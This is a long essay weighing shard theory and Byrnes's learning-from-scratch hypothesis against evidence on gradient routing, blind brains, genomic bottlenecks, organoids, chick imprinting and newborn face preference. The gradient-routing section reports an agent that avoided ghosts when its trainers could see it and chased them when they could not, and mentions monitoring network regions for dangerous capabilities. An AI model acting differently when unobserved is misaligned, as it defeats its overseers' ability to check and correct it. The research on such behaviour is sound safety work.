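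Miller was also using "fear of death" in a much wider sense. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, and many prey animals have eyes on the sides of their heads. He counts both as ways in which evolution has encoded a fear of death. Turner can accept such cases, because they depend on what an animal senses, but he doubted they show that genes can attach motives to learned concepts. He gave a made-up example. Suppose adult frogs learn that a certain undercurrent is deadly, but nothing they can sense warns them of it in advance. Evolution might be unable to make frogs avoid that undercurrent, and a biologist who saw all the dangers that frogs do avoid would never notice the gap. This is a fair point, but if well-adapted animals would look the same whether or not genes can attach motives to learned concepts, then observing them cannot support Turner either.

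By the end of the exchange, the two men agreed on most points. Turner accepted that selection has shaped people to care more about their own group, and maintained only that selection did so without a circuit that detects thoughts about the group.

### Less direct routes

Byrnes doubts that people have an inborn fear of death. A simpler explanation is that nearly everyone comes to fear death because it would prevent them from getting or protecting anything else they value. A commenter on Turner's essay remarked that he would also hate to have his arm turned into a balloon animal, although evolution did not prepare him for that.

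Another contributor thought that genes could pick out a learned concept. They might encode a few rough examples and later connect a circuit to whichever neurons respond to them most strongly. For death, the examples might be that it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves an enemy unable to act. The genome would not have to define the concept's exact boundary. One objection was that adults often have to explain to children that death is bad, and that it is not a long sleep or a journey. If the aversion were inborn, children should show it as soon as they grasp the concept. Turner objected that the examples rely on concepts, such as illness, that are also learned, so genes would have the same difficulty locating them. He considered such schemes possible, but compared them to alignment proposals that sound plausible until somebody tries them.

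A third proposal is that genes influence learned concepts through the body. Long before animals had a cortex, they had circuits that regulated hunger, fear and body chemistry. If the cortex learns partly by predicting the bodily states these circuits produce, its concepts become tied to the older circuits as it learns. Imagining a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can set off the old fear response, although no gene refers to weapons. Turner expected that some of this happens, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. Byrnes also thinks genes could dispose people to fear death specifically, provided the mechanism works through learning, and his thought assessors are one proposal for how it might. The last step of Turner's argument allows for routes like this.

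### Predictable places, and people born blind

A stronger challenge, which Turner himself considered, is that concepts may form in predictable places in the brain, so the genome could encode where they will be. Perhaps every brain first learns to detect edges, then learns shapes in a neighbouring area, and then forms its concept of a person at a reliable distance from both. Genes could place a detector at that spot before the concept forms.

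Turner answered that people born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain, so their concept of a person should be in a very different position relative to everything else. A detector placed for sighted people would miss it. If such a detector were an important cause of caring about others, blind people would care less about others, and Turner assumes they do not. He concluded that either the detector does not exist or it does not explain why people care.

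The reasoning is sound if blindness moves the concept. One reader doubted this at the time, because a brain can differ physically without differing in how it represents people. Brain scans give this doubt considerable support. The fusiform face area, a patch of cortex near the base of the skull, responds more strongly to faces than to other objects, and its location varies relatively little among adults, according to *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*. MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind* reports that N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues scanned 15 people blind since birth while they handled 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes. Touching the faces activated the same area as in sighted people. The researchers also measured how closely activity in the face area tracked activity elsewhere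 in the brain. A computer model trained on these measurements in sighted people could predict where the face area would be in blind people, and vice versa.

*Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) describes a study in which 14 people born blind listened to sounds related not only to faces but also to bodies, scenes and objects. The study concluded that visual experience is not the origin of the ventral visual cortex's specialization for different categories.

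For Turner's argument, the regions that people use to think about other minds matter more than the face area. *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases* (Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe, 2009) found a typical network of these regions in adults who had been blind from birth. Later results are more mixed. *Social cognition in the blind brain* (Arioli, Ricciardi and Cattaneo, 2020) combined 17 studies with a total of 212 blind participants and concluded that the large-scale organization of the social brain survives blindness. But activity was more concentrated in the left hemisphere than in sighted people, and a direct test found no significant overlap between the two groups. The paper attributes the lack of significant overlap to the small number of studies, and an analysis of all the participants together did find a shared area on the right side. *Neural correlates of theory of mind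 reasoning in congenitally blind children* (Richardson, Saxe and Bedny, 2023) compared 17 blind children with 114 sighted ones and found that the blind children's brains responded in a similar pattern, but more weakly.

Genes alone may not fix these places. Saxe told MIT News that the layout might be genetically programmed or might depend on other experience, such as language. Language does seem to matter, since Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that one of the regions becomes specialized later in deaf children whose parents did not know sign language when the children were born.

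Turner's claim that the concept of a person moves to a radically different position therefore looks wrong at the scale of brain regions, though his conclusion may still hold for particular thoughts. A brain scan averages over very large numbers of neurons. If a region becomes active during any story about what somebody believes, its overall activity cannot distinguish a thought about a dead grandmother from a thought about a neighbour. But a circuit connected to that region might detect that a person is thinking about *somebody*, which is close to what Turner said genes could not bring about. None of these studies looked for thoughts about death.

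### From 4% to 30%

In the original essay, Turner estimated a less than 4% chance that evolution had found some way to detect thoughts about other people. After talking to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, he raised his estimate to about 8%, though the new figure was for the broader claim that genes have access to several interesting mental events.

On 29 August 2022, he lowered his estimate to 3% because of a 1950s dispute about instinct. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, held that chicks are born with a tendency to peck. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman answered that pecking develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg, and that calling it innate does not help explain how it develops. This is rather weak evidence for the revision. It shows that a behaviour that looks inborn can still have developed from earlier movements, but pecking is itself a movement,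 and the question was whether genes can attach a motive to a learned concept.

The largest change came on 21 October 2024, when Turner raised his estimate to 30%. He did so because of gradient routing, a method of training neural networks that he and his coauthors had introduced that month in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024).

### How gradient routing works

When a neural network learns from an example, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The result is called the gradient. The program works backwards from the output, so that every part of the network that contributed to the error receives a share of the correction. Gradient routing multiplies this correcting signal by a number, called a mask, on its way back. If a part *v* of the network feeds into several later parts *u*, the rule is:

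signal at *v* = sum over all *u* of (mask × signal at *u* × effect of *v* on *u*)

Training is ordinary when every mask is set to 1. A mask of 0 blocks the signal along that connection. Because the masks can differ between examples, programmers can choose which examples change which parts of the network. The masks affect only learning, and the whole network still produces each output.

In the simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. They let the digits 0 to 4 train only the first half of the numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only the second half. They also added a penalty that kept the numbers small. A separate network that received only the second half could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

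Cloud and colleagues then trained a language model with 303 million weights. Whenever the next word in the text was "California", they let the model learn only through a single position in the list of numbers that its layers pass to one another. After training, the words that best matched this position were forms of "California", followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona, which they had not routed. Adding to the number at that position was enough to make the model write about California.

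They call this spread to related material "absorption". Their explanation is that the chosen examples first create a useful feature in the region, such as one for western states. The network then uses that feature on related examples too, which reduces its errors on them, so training does less to build the same feature elsewhere. Consistent with this explanation, absorption did not occur with an earlier method in which only one of the separate modules works at a time.

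Knowledge in a known place is also easier to remove. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words connected with virology in a larger model, deleted the region, and then briefly retrained the model, partly on two virology texts. Its error rose by 0.182 on virology and by 0.032 on general text. With the 20 words excluded, the error on virology still rose by 0.171, so the region had held more than those words.

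In another experiment, an agent in a small grid could walk to a diamond or a ghost, and its trainers could only sometimes see which one it had reached. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts when the trainers could see the outcome and to walk to nearby ghosts when they could not. With gradient routing, the trainers put diamond-seeking and ghost-seeking into separate modules and then used only the diamond module. This worked better than the alternatives even when the trainers could check only about 1% of the squares.

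The method is sensitive to the choice of examples, region and masks, and the networks often became worse at other tasks. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved it and tested absorption more directly. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, and confined Spanish to a small part of the network. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million words and word fragments, so that it could change any part. The rest of the network learned only as much from this text as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 words and fragments, less than 1% of the amount. Measurements in another model explained this by showing that, even without masks, Spanish text mostly changed the part that already specialized in Spanish. Leakage into the rest of the network fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, although all are tiny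 by current standards. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses similar masks to move hazardous knowledge that a model already has into parts that developers can remove.

This makes the first of Turner's three options more plausible for AI systems, since developers can decide in advance roughly where in a model a concept will be. Cloud and colleagues suggest that developers could then monitor that region to detect when the model is using a dangerous capability.

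### What this implies for brains

In his 2022 argument, Turner assumed that a concept's location in the brain isn't predetermined, so the genome would need some way to locate it. Gradient routing lets a programmer choose the location in advance, in a network whose weights start out random. The chosen region does nothing useful before training, so the network still learns from scratch in Byrnes's sense. But the programmer could wire a connection to that region before training and know roughly what its activity will come to represent. Random initialization alone therefore doesn't rule out a hardwired connection to a learned concept.

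Absorption matters here because any labels genes could supply would be crude. Suppose an inborn face detector made one patch of cortex learn quickly whenever a face was in view. If cortex behaved like these networks, that patch might come to hold much of what a child knows about people, including those who are not present, and an inborn circuit could respond to activity there. This is speculation. Turner wrote only that it seems possible for the genome to direct learning to particular areas of the cortex, but unclear whether it can or does. Cloud and colleagues experimented on artificial networks, in which a program calculates every gradient and a person chooses every mask, so their results are not evidence that brains do anything similar.

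Brains might reach a similar result without masks. Kanwisher suggests that the face area develops where it does partly because connections to higher-level regions are already present at birth. If she is right, genetically specified wiring could determine what a patch of cortex comes to represent, and so give other inborn circuits a predictable place to connect.

Death is a harder case than faces because it is unclear what the label would be. Cloud and colleagues could choose the word "California" because they already knew which concept they wanted to confine. Genes would need a label that inborn circuits can sense and that regularly accompanies death. One reader of Miller's critique imagined nasal receptors that trigger disgust at the smell of rotting corpses, but most thoughts about dying don't involve a smell. The region would probably also be imprecise. The position for California also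 matched Oregon and Texas, and a region that learned from corpses might respond to illness, injury and spoiled meat. A circuit that punished activity there would make people uneasy about all of these, whereas the circuit Turner had ruled out would fire only at the thought of death.

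## The cortex at birth: how much is already wired?

Turner's argument about the fear of death assumes that nobody can predict the fine wiring of the cortex, an assumption he and Pope took largely from Byrnes. In the first version of *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes held that 96% of the brain by volume learns from scratch. In July 2024 he lowered the figure to "more than 90%" because he had decided that the pallidum and thalamus do not clearly belong in the group. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum about 10%. He is "quite confident" of the hypothesis but would not be surprised by minor exceptions.

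Evidence that part of the cortex, striatum or cerebellum gives an animal useful signals before any learning would directly contradict Byrnes. Other kinds of inborn order would not, because his definition of learning from scratch allows for inborn learning rules and large-scale wiring. Much of the evidence people cite against him concerns these other kinds of order.

Byrnes's main reason for believing the hypothesis is how well it has worked for him. For years he has tried to explain facts in neuroscience and psychology while assuming that the cortex had to learn everything it does. The assumption rules out so many explanations that he would expect to get stuck quickly if it were false, but he keeps finding explanations that satisfy him. This evidence is hard for anyone else to weigh, because Byrnes both chooses the facts and judges the explanations, and nobody has made a similar effort with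 a rival assumption. Few neuroscientists discuss the question in these terms. When Byrnes asked a veteran of the field for an up-to-date reference, they suggested a book that was 25 years old.

### Newborns and the brainstem

Newborns can already do some useful things. If the cortex is useless at first, either other parts of the brain produce these behaviours or the baby learned them in the womb. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and that this control emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. They think people studying child development have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces.

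Byrnes is wary of apparent counterexamples. Two respected books report that newborns stick out their tongues to imitate adults, but researchers have argued about this for decades, and babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Even when a behaviour is real, a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn it. It is also hard to tell which part of a baby's brain produces the behaviour.

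The late arrival of cortical control fits his hypothesis, but it could also occur if the cortex contained useful circuits at birth whose connections to the brainstem and spinal cord had not yet matured. Babies would move the same way in both cases, so studies of movement alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

### One algorithm for the whole cortex

According to the hypothesis of cortical uniformity, the regions of an adult's cortex that handle sight, hearing, movement, language and planning all run roughly the same algorithm. Byrnes thinks that anyone who accepts this should also accept that the cortex learns from scratch. A single learning algorithm can acquire very different abilities from different data, as when engineers train the same type of network to produce text, images or robot movements. If the abilities were inborn, each region would presumably need its own circuits,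 and it is hard to see how the regions could then all run the same algorithm.

The cortex varies across regions. Most of it has between three and six layers of cells, and a 2016 study distinguished 180 areas. Byrnes regards these differences as different settings of one algorithm. He points out that the three-layered cortex changes gradually into the six-layered kind, whereas two unrelated algorithms would have no working versions in between. Jan, the commenter who had doubted that a brain has a definite starting point, replied that regions also differ in how they develop, and that only Jeff Hawkins, a well-known advocate of uniformity, believes the cortex is literally uniform. Byrnes then quoted Hawkins saying that there are variations, and that the question is how much the regions have in common.

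Experiments on ferrets provide some of the best support for uniformity. Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT disconnected the auditory part of the thalamus from the ears in newborn ferrets, and nerve fibres from the eyes grew into it instead. The auditory cortex then received visual signals as the animals grew up. Sur's group reported in 2000 that many of its cells responded best to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do, and that they formed a map of angles, though a less orderly one than usual. When signals from a light reached only the rewired cortex, the ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to lights, not sounds.

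Similarly, the visual cortex of people who lose their sight early in life becomes active when they read Braille. When Leonardo Cohen and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to this area in 1997, the readers made more mistakes, so the visual cortex was apparently helping them to read.

These findings count strongly against the idea that each region contains a fixed module for one job, but they don't show that the wiring is random at first. Every region might begin with some useful structure that is general enough to serve several senses, or that later experience can overwrite. The ferrets' untidy maps suggest that the auditory cortex initially differed somewhat from the visual cortex. The flexibility also has limits, since the usual face area responds when blind people touch a face. Byrnes can attribute that response to inborn long-range wiring, which his definition permits.

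### Pattern separation

Byrnes's most specific argument is about pattern separation, in which a brain mixes its signals at random before learning from them.

Suppose a berry is good to eat if it is either red or soft, poisonous if it is both, and tasteless if it is neither. A very simple learner gives redness and softness a weight each, adds up the weights of whichever are present, and eats the berry if the total is above 0.5. To eat berries that are only red and berries that are only soft, it must make each weight greater than 0.5. But then a berry that is both red and soft gets a total above 1, so no choice of weights lets the learner eat all the good berries and avoid the poisonous ones.

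Now add a wide layer of cells in front of the learner. Each cell receives a few signals picked at random and fires only when enough of them are active. By luck, one of these cells receives "red" and "soft" and fires only when both are present. The learner can give it a weight of −2:

| Berry | Red (weight 1) | Soft (weight 1) | Both (weight −2) | Total | Eat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
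| Soft only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Red and soft | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | no |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The extra cell needed no design or training. A wide enough layer will contain cells for a great many combinations, and the learner can use the few that help and ignore the others.

The layer also separates similar situations, which gives it its name. Two situations might share 25 of their 30 active input signals, so whatever the animal learned about one would affect its response to the other. Suppose each situation instead activates 100 of the layer's 10,000 cells. If those cells were chosen completely at random, two situations would share on average only 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 cell.

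An engineer would normally train the extra layer too, by sending corrections backwards through the network. Byrnes doubts that biological neurons can easily do this through several layers, whereas correcting a single layer takes only a simple rule. Jan thought Byrnes was too dismissive of recent proposals for how neurons might do it.

Tiny neurons called granule cells appear to carry out pattern separation in several parts of the brain. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. They also occur in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in layer 4 of many areas of the cortex, where much of the input arrives. Fruit flies have cells that seem to do the same job.

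Byrnes believes that within a small cluster of granule cells, chance determines which cell connects to which signal. He doubts that the genome has room to specify the connections of 50 billion cells, and in fruit flies the wiring of the corresponding cells differs even between genetically identical animals. If he is right, the neurons that receive the mixed signals cannot interpret them without learning. Jan had asked why evolution would not give the cortex a head start, such as an inborn idea of an edge. Byrnes's view would answer this, because evolution could not prepare a neuron for signals whose meaning depends on chance.

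Jan accepted the pattern-separation argument for the cerebellum and for flies, but not for the cortex. Sensory areas of the cortex contain orderly maps, so granule cells that are close together tend to respond to similar things. It therefore matters little which of these neighbours a neuron connects to, and the wiring of the next layer could have evolved to rely on the map. The connections out of layer 4 also follow specific patterns in mature animals, although these might be a product of learning. The motor cortex has no clear layer of granule cells. Pattern separation is thus a good reason to believe that the cerebellum learns from scratch, but a much weaker reason to believe it of the cortex, where shard theory places most of what people value.

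### What fits in a genome

Byrnes's remark about the cerebellum is a version of a more general argument. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). Each base pair is one of four possibilities, so it can carry two bits. Rough estimates put the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, at 100 trillion.

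- The genome can hold 3.2 billion × 2 = 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes.
- A single bit for each synapse, recording only whether it is strong or weak, would take 100 trillion bits, about 16,000 times what the genome can hold.
- Picking out one neuron among roughly 86 billion takes about 36 bits. A list that gave the target of every synapse would therefore take 3,600 trillion bits, or about 560,000 times what the genome can hold.

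The genome also has to encode the rest of the body. This shortage of genetic information arises only in animals with large brains, though. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and several thousand synapses, and its genome of 100 million base pairs is large enough to list all of them many times over.

The calculation assumes that genes would have to list the connections one by one, but a short rule such as "connect each neuron to all its neighbours within a tenth of a millimetre" would specify an enormous number of them. Short rules cannot produce every possible pattern, however. There are at most 2 to the power of 6.4 billion different genomes of this length, but 2 to the power of 100 trillion ways to make each synapse strong or weak, so almost none of those arrangements has a genome that could specify it. Genes could not encode the particular connections that store a woman's memory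 of her grandmother's kitchen, but they might well encode a regular pattern that is useful to everybody.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador also starts from the genome's limited space, but comes to nearly the opposite conclusion from Byrnes. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) argues that the brain's wiring must be compressed into the genome through a "genomic bottleneck". He thinks that most animal behaviour is encoded this way and owes little to clever learning algorithms. Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single unit and never considers whether the cortex and the brainstem might differ completely in how much of their wiring is innate. The objection is fair, because an animal that can walk within hours of birth may owe that ability to its brainstem.

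Zador and others tested the idea of compression on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). A small network represented the genome and a large one represented the brain. Each neuron in the large network had a label, much as real neurons carry molecules that guide their connections. The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strongly to connect them.

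For example, a hypothetical layer in which 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others has a million connection strengths. Ten bits are enough to label each neuron, so the small network needs 20 inputs to identify the two neurons in a connection. If it has 30 units in the middle and one output, it contains (20 × 30) + 30 + 30 + 1 = 661 adjustable numbers, or about one for every 1,500 connection strengths it generates.

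Training takes place in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the large network learns during its "lifetime". In the outer loop, which corresponds to evolution, the small network changes so that later large networks start out better. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of brain-inspired approaches to AI safety, reports that networks built from compressed genomes keep their innate performance, so they can do useful work before any training of their own. Compression also favours simple wiring patterns that suit more than one task. In a follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a network learned a series of tasks, adding new modules as it went. With ordinary training, the newest modules had noticeably more complicated wiring than the others, but wiring generated by a compressed genome stayed simple throughout.

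A cortex built like this would not learn from scratch, because it would be useful from the start. Shuvaev and colleagues also argue that, under a wide range of conditions, evolution favours animals with as much innate ability as possible, which was Jan's point. The experiments show that a small genome is no obstacle to this in principle. They cannot show that evolution built these abilities into the cortex, because it could have put them in the brainstem instead.

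### Activity before the eyes open

Jan's strongest example came from recordings in the visual cortex. Researchers sewed shut the eyelids of young animals before they had seen anything, and found neurons that already responded best to lines at particular angles. This tuning helps an animal see, so the finding seems to contradict Byrnes.

Byrnes asked whether the visual cortex would still develop in the same way without retinal waves, the bursts of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before an animal can see. During these waves, signals from neighbouring cells rise and fall together, much as they do when a real edge passes in front of the eye. Jan answered that blocking the waves disrupts the visual cortex about as badly as if the animal had been born without eyes. Mice with a mutation that makes the waves less coordinated fail to follow moving stripes with their gaze.

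Byrnes replies that the waves may serve as fake sensory data, from which the cortex learns before the real data arrive. If so, the tuned neurons do not contradict his hypothesis. But the hypothesis then allows genes a great deal of influence over what the cortex contains. They would determine what it learns from the waves without specifying its connections, and every healthy animal would learn the same thing, as Byrnes's imaginary songbirds all learn their song.

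It is also uncertain whether the cortex learns from the pattern of the waves or just needs some activity to grow properly. Experiments that silence only one source of signals have a further problem, which Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) explain in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*. Neighbouring inputs stay active and may take over the silenced territory, so the damage could come from this competition instead of from the missing signals.

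Researchers silenced the entire brains of developing zebrafish. Zebrafish larvae turn and swim along with a moving pattern of stripes, a response that keeps currents from carrying them away. Fish raised in complete darkness turned the correct way 94.9% of the time, compared with 96.7% for normal fish, and were already at 94% on their first attempt. The researchers kept other fish in an anaesthetic that blocks the electrical impulses of neurons, from 36 hours after fertilization until the sixth day, which covers the period when the nervous system forms. After the drug washed out, these fish chose the correct direction 75–90% of the time, and their brains contained the usual types of neuron tuned to leftward or rightward motion. However, they swam less than half as often as normal fish, which may be partly due to defects in their bodies.

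So genes can build a finely tuned visual circuit without help from neural activity, at least in a small brain. This does not contradict Byrnes, because the researchers looked mainly at the fish's tectum, pretectum and hindbrain. The tectum corresponds to part of the mammalian brainstem, which Byrnes expects to work from the start. But the result does rule out arguing that a cortex must learn its tuning simply because tuning is too complicated for genes to produce.

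Barabási and Engert have since drawn a much broader conclusion with André Ferreira Castro in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*. As Barabási summarises it in Harvard MCB's *Innate or Earned?*, they distinguish three processes. Genetically controlled development builds most of the circuits an animal needs for daily survival. Rapid learning of something truly new is powerful but seldom necessary. Continuous small adjustments mostly keep existing circuits stable. They suggest that humans appear to learn everything partly because their infants finish developing after birth, whereas many other animals are "born ready".

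If this is true of the human cortex, Byrnes is wrong about it. It would also explain Blumberg and Adolph's findings differently, since the cortex might take control of movement during the first year because it is still maturing. However, the paper's experiment is weak support for such a general claim because it concerns a reflex-like response in a fish larva. It provides little evidence about a cortex that can learn to read Braille with an area that normally handles sight.

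### Firing sequences in a dish

Brain organoids, small clumps of tissue grown from stem cells, let researchers study young human brain tissue that has never received signals from the senses. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues placed slices of organoids on a chip with 26,400 recording sites. The neurons fired in bursts lasting a few tenths of a second. In eight human organoids, an average of 28% of the neurons fired at least twice in every burst, in much the same order each time. The order remained stable for hours.

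The researchers found similar sequences in slices of cortex from newborn mice. They found none when they separated the cells of a mouse's cortex and let them reconnect in a flat layer. The sequences therefore seem to depend on how the tissue organises itself as it grows.

UC Santa Cruz headlined its 2025 announcement "Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions for understanding the world". In the final version of the paper, van der Molen and colleagues draw a more careful conclusion, that the sequences do not come from experience and that an architecture established during development constrains them. An organoid has no senses or muscles, so its sequences cannot represent the outside world or improve any behaviour. The experiment also does not completely separate wiring from learning, because the organoids had been active for months. *The brain that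 builds itself*, a LessWrong essay, explains that the activity of an immature circuit adds and removes synapses, which changes the activity in turn.

Some neuroscientists think that a brain later attaches these ready-made sequences to its experiences. Byrnes discussed György Buzsáki's version of this idea, in which the brain starts with a "preexisting dictionary of nonsense words" that acquire meaning when they coincide with important events. It reminded Byrnes of the lottery ticket hypothesis in machine learning, which holds that a large random network already contains, by luck, smaller networks that are well suited to a task, and that training brings them out. The organoid findings are compatible with learning from scratch, because a brain would still have to learn what the sequences refer to before it could use them. The findings are evidence against the idea that the early cortex has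 no structure, but Byrnes does not believe that either.

### Useless at birth, but not random

Evolution might also prepare a brain to learn quickly without giving it any abilities at birth. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated this with small artificial networks. Each network practised a task briefly, and those that did best after practice became parents. Their offspring inherited the parents' initial weights, with small random changes, but nothing the parents had learned.

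In one task, a network had to keep a pole upright on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, newborn networks kept it up for about 5 steps, no better than an untrained network, which lasted 7 or so. Yet their choices to move left or right agreed with those of skilled networks more often than chance. In another task, the networks learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Random networks needed an average of 1,597 rounds of training to reach the required standard. Networks with 4,000 generations of ancestors needed 148, although they too performed badly before training.

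*eLife* published the work with reviews that rate the evidence as incomplete. One reviewer wanted a comparison with networks that had received short bursts of training and random changes but no selection, to show how much selection contributed. Another thought the method was close to a rediscovery of earlier ones, and suspected that the evolved weights simply pushed all the items apart, which would make them easier to distinguish later.

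Even so, the networks learn from scratch by Byrnes's definition, because their outputs are useless at first, yet they are not randomly initialized. The two claims usually go together. Pope and Turner assume that the cortex is randomly initialized, and Turner's argument needs this stronger claim, or something close to it. Networks that descend from a common ancestor begin with nearly the same weights, so the same units might come to encode the same concepts in all of them. Evolution could then wire an inborn circuit to the units for a particular concept. Midler and Vazquez did not test this.

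Each simulated network inherited every weight from its parent, but the human genome is too small to specify a brain's starting weights that way. Midler and Vazquez point out that genes do not encode the strengths of individual synapses, although they can encode coarse wiring between regions. An inherited head start in the cortex would have to be similarly coarse, and it would help an inborn circuit find the right region much more than the right neurons.

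## Chicks, monkeys and infants: preferences that need little learning

Shard theory allows for inborn reflexes, reward circuits and habits of attention. It is much harder to reconcile with an animal that cares about something before any reward has taught it to. Several well-known experiments on newborn animals and babies seem to have found such cases, but newborns can show a preference in different ways. A newborn may look at one thing for longer than another, which shows only what catches its attention. If it makes an effort to bring the thing back into view, then seeing it is probably rewarding. The baby in the juice story eventually does something more demanding when it chooses between actions according to whether they lead to juice.

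### A chick and its mother

Soon after hatching, a chick learns what its mother looks like just by seeing her, and then stays close to her. Biologists call this filial imprinting. Lorenz made it famous with goslings that hatched in an incubator and became attached to the first moving thing they saw, which was his boots, according to *Attraction to Motion* (2005). In laboratories, chicks have imprinted on plastic cylinders and computer displays. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports that chicks can imprint on an object after looking at it for fifteen minutes, although they form stronger attachments to objects they would have approached anyway.

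To find out what chicks approach without learning, experimenters hatch them in the dark so that the test objects are the first things they see. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* describes a test in which chicks preferred a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken, to a box covered in scrambled pieces of one. The arrangement of the head and neck seems to matter most, but the preference is not very precise. Morton and Johnson (1991) report in *CONSPEC and CONLERN* that the head and neck of another species of about the same size attract chicks just as well.

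Chicks also prefer things that move like animals. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and Fabio Marconato describe showing newly hatched chicks animations made only of points of light, placed where an animal's joints would be. The chicks went towards the patterns that moved like an animal, even when the animal was a cat. But *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* reports a failure to find another plausible preference.

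Detectors of this kind work on signals from the eye, so Turner does not object to them. A rough template for a head and neck, with a preference for things that move like animals, will usually lead a chick to a hen, and the chick can then learn what that hen looks like by watching her. Evolution therefore did not have to give the chick a concept of its mother.

Two separate brain systems seem to do these jobs. If experimenters damage a forebrain region called the IMM before a chick has seen anything, the chick never learns to prefer a particular object. If they damage it shortly after imprinting, the chick loses its preference. In both cases, the chick still approaches a stuffed hen. Researchers are less sure where the inborn template is. One candidate was the tectum, part of the midbrain, but *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes a study that found no difference in activity there between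 chicks that preferred the intact fowl and chicks that preferred the scrambled one.

The damaged chicks could still learn to step on one of two pedals when doing so gave them a view of an attractive object. The view must therefore act as a reward even without the memory that imprinting creates. An inborn circuit that rewards a chick for seeing certain things is as compatible with shard theory as one that rewards a baby for tasting sugar.

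Imprinting itself fits shard theory less neatly. In an experiment by Bolhuis and Johnson, some chicks could press a pedal to see a red box. Each was paired with a chick that saw the box at the same moments, regardless of what that chick was doing. Both groups later preferred the box equally. In the juice story, reward strengthens the actions and thoughts that led to it, but the paired chicks had done nothing to make the box appear. Pope and Turner could reply that both groups found seeing the box rewarding and were looking at it at the time, so both learned to look at it and go to it. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but a simpler explanation is that the chick's brain stores whatever conspicuous thing it sees early on, and inborn wiring makes the chick follow that thing.

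On this simpler account, genes would have attached a motive to something learned, which Turner thought they could hardly ever do. They would not have to specify which neurons will encode the mother, as long as the memory forms in a region they have already connected to the circuits for following. But chicks with a damaged IMM also fail to learn which foods they dislike, so the region holds other kinds of memory. If any activity there triggered following, a chick would follow a food it had learned to avoid. Something more specific than the memory's location must distinguish the mother from the food, and these experiments do not identify it.

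### Faces in the first hour of life

Morton and Johnson proposed that human babies also have two systems, an inborn one that directs their attention to faces and another that learns about the faces they see. They called the first CONSPEC, from "conspecific", a member of the same species, and the second CONLERN. One referee congratulated them on their "temerity", since most developmental psychologists had rejected the idea of inborn knowledge of faces nearly twenty years earlier.

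They started with a puzzle about when babies prefer faces. In 1975, Goren, Sarty and Wu reported that babies with a median age of nine minutes turned further to follow a moving drawing of a face than a scrambled one. The delivery staff had worn partial masks, so the babies had seen very little of a real face. Yet month-old babies looked at faces and scrambled faces for equally long, and babies began to prefer faces only at about two months. If babies learn this preference gradually, it is odd that they have it at birth and then lose it for a while.

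Johnson, Morton and colleagues first repeated the 1975 experiment with 24 babies who were on average 37 minutes old. Their eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and a blank head shape through 21. Having any pattern at all therefore made more difference than whether the pattern was a face. The researchers then tested older babies on a slowly rotating chair, where they had to turn their heads to keep a picture in view. Babies of about four weeks turned further for a face than for two of the three altered versions. This difference had disappeared by five or six weeks and was still absent at ten weeks, the age at which babies looked longest at faces in the ordinary test.

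Since one preference fades while the other appears, Morton and Johnson concluded that they come from different mechanisms. One, CONSPEC, makes a newborn turn towards a face at the edge of its vision, and probably works through older parts of the brain below the cortex. Its template may be only three dark blobs placed like two eyes and a mouth, because newborns did not clearly distinguish that pattern from a proper drawing of a face. The other, CONLERN, depends on the cortex and takes over in the second or third month. By about five months, 12 of 15 babies looked at a still drawing of a face less than at any of the scrambled ones, as if they had grown bored with it. When the researchers made the features move, the babies again looked longest at the face.

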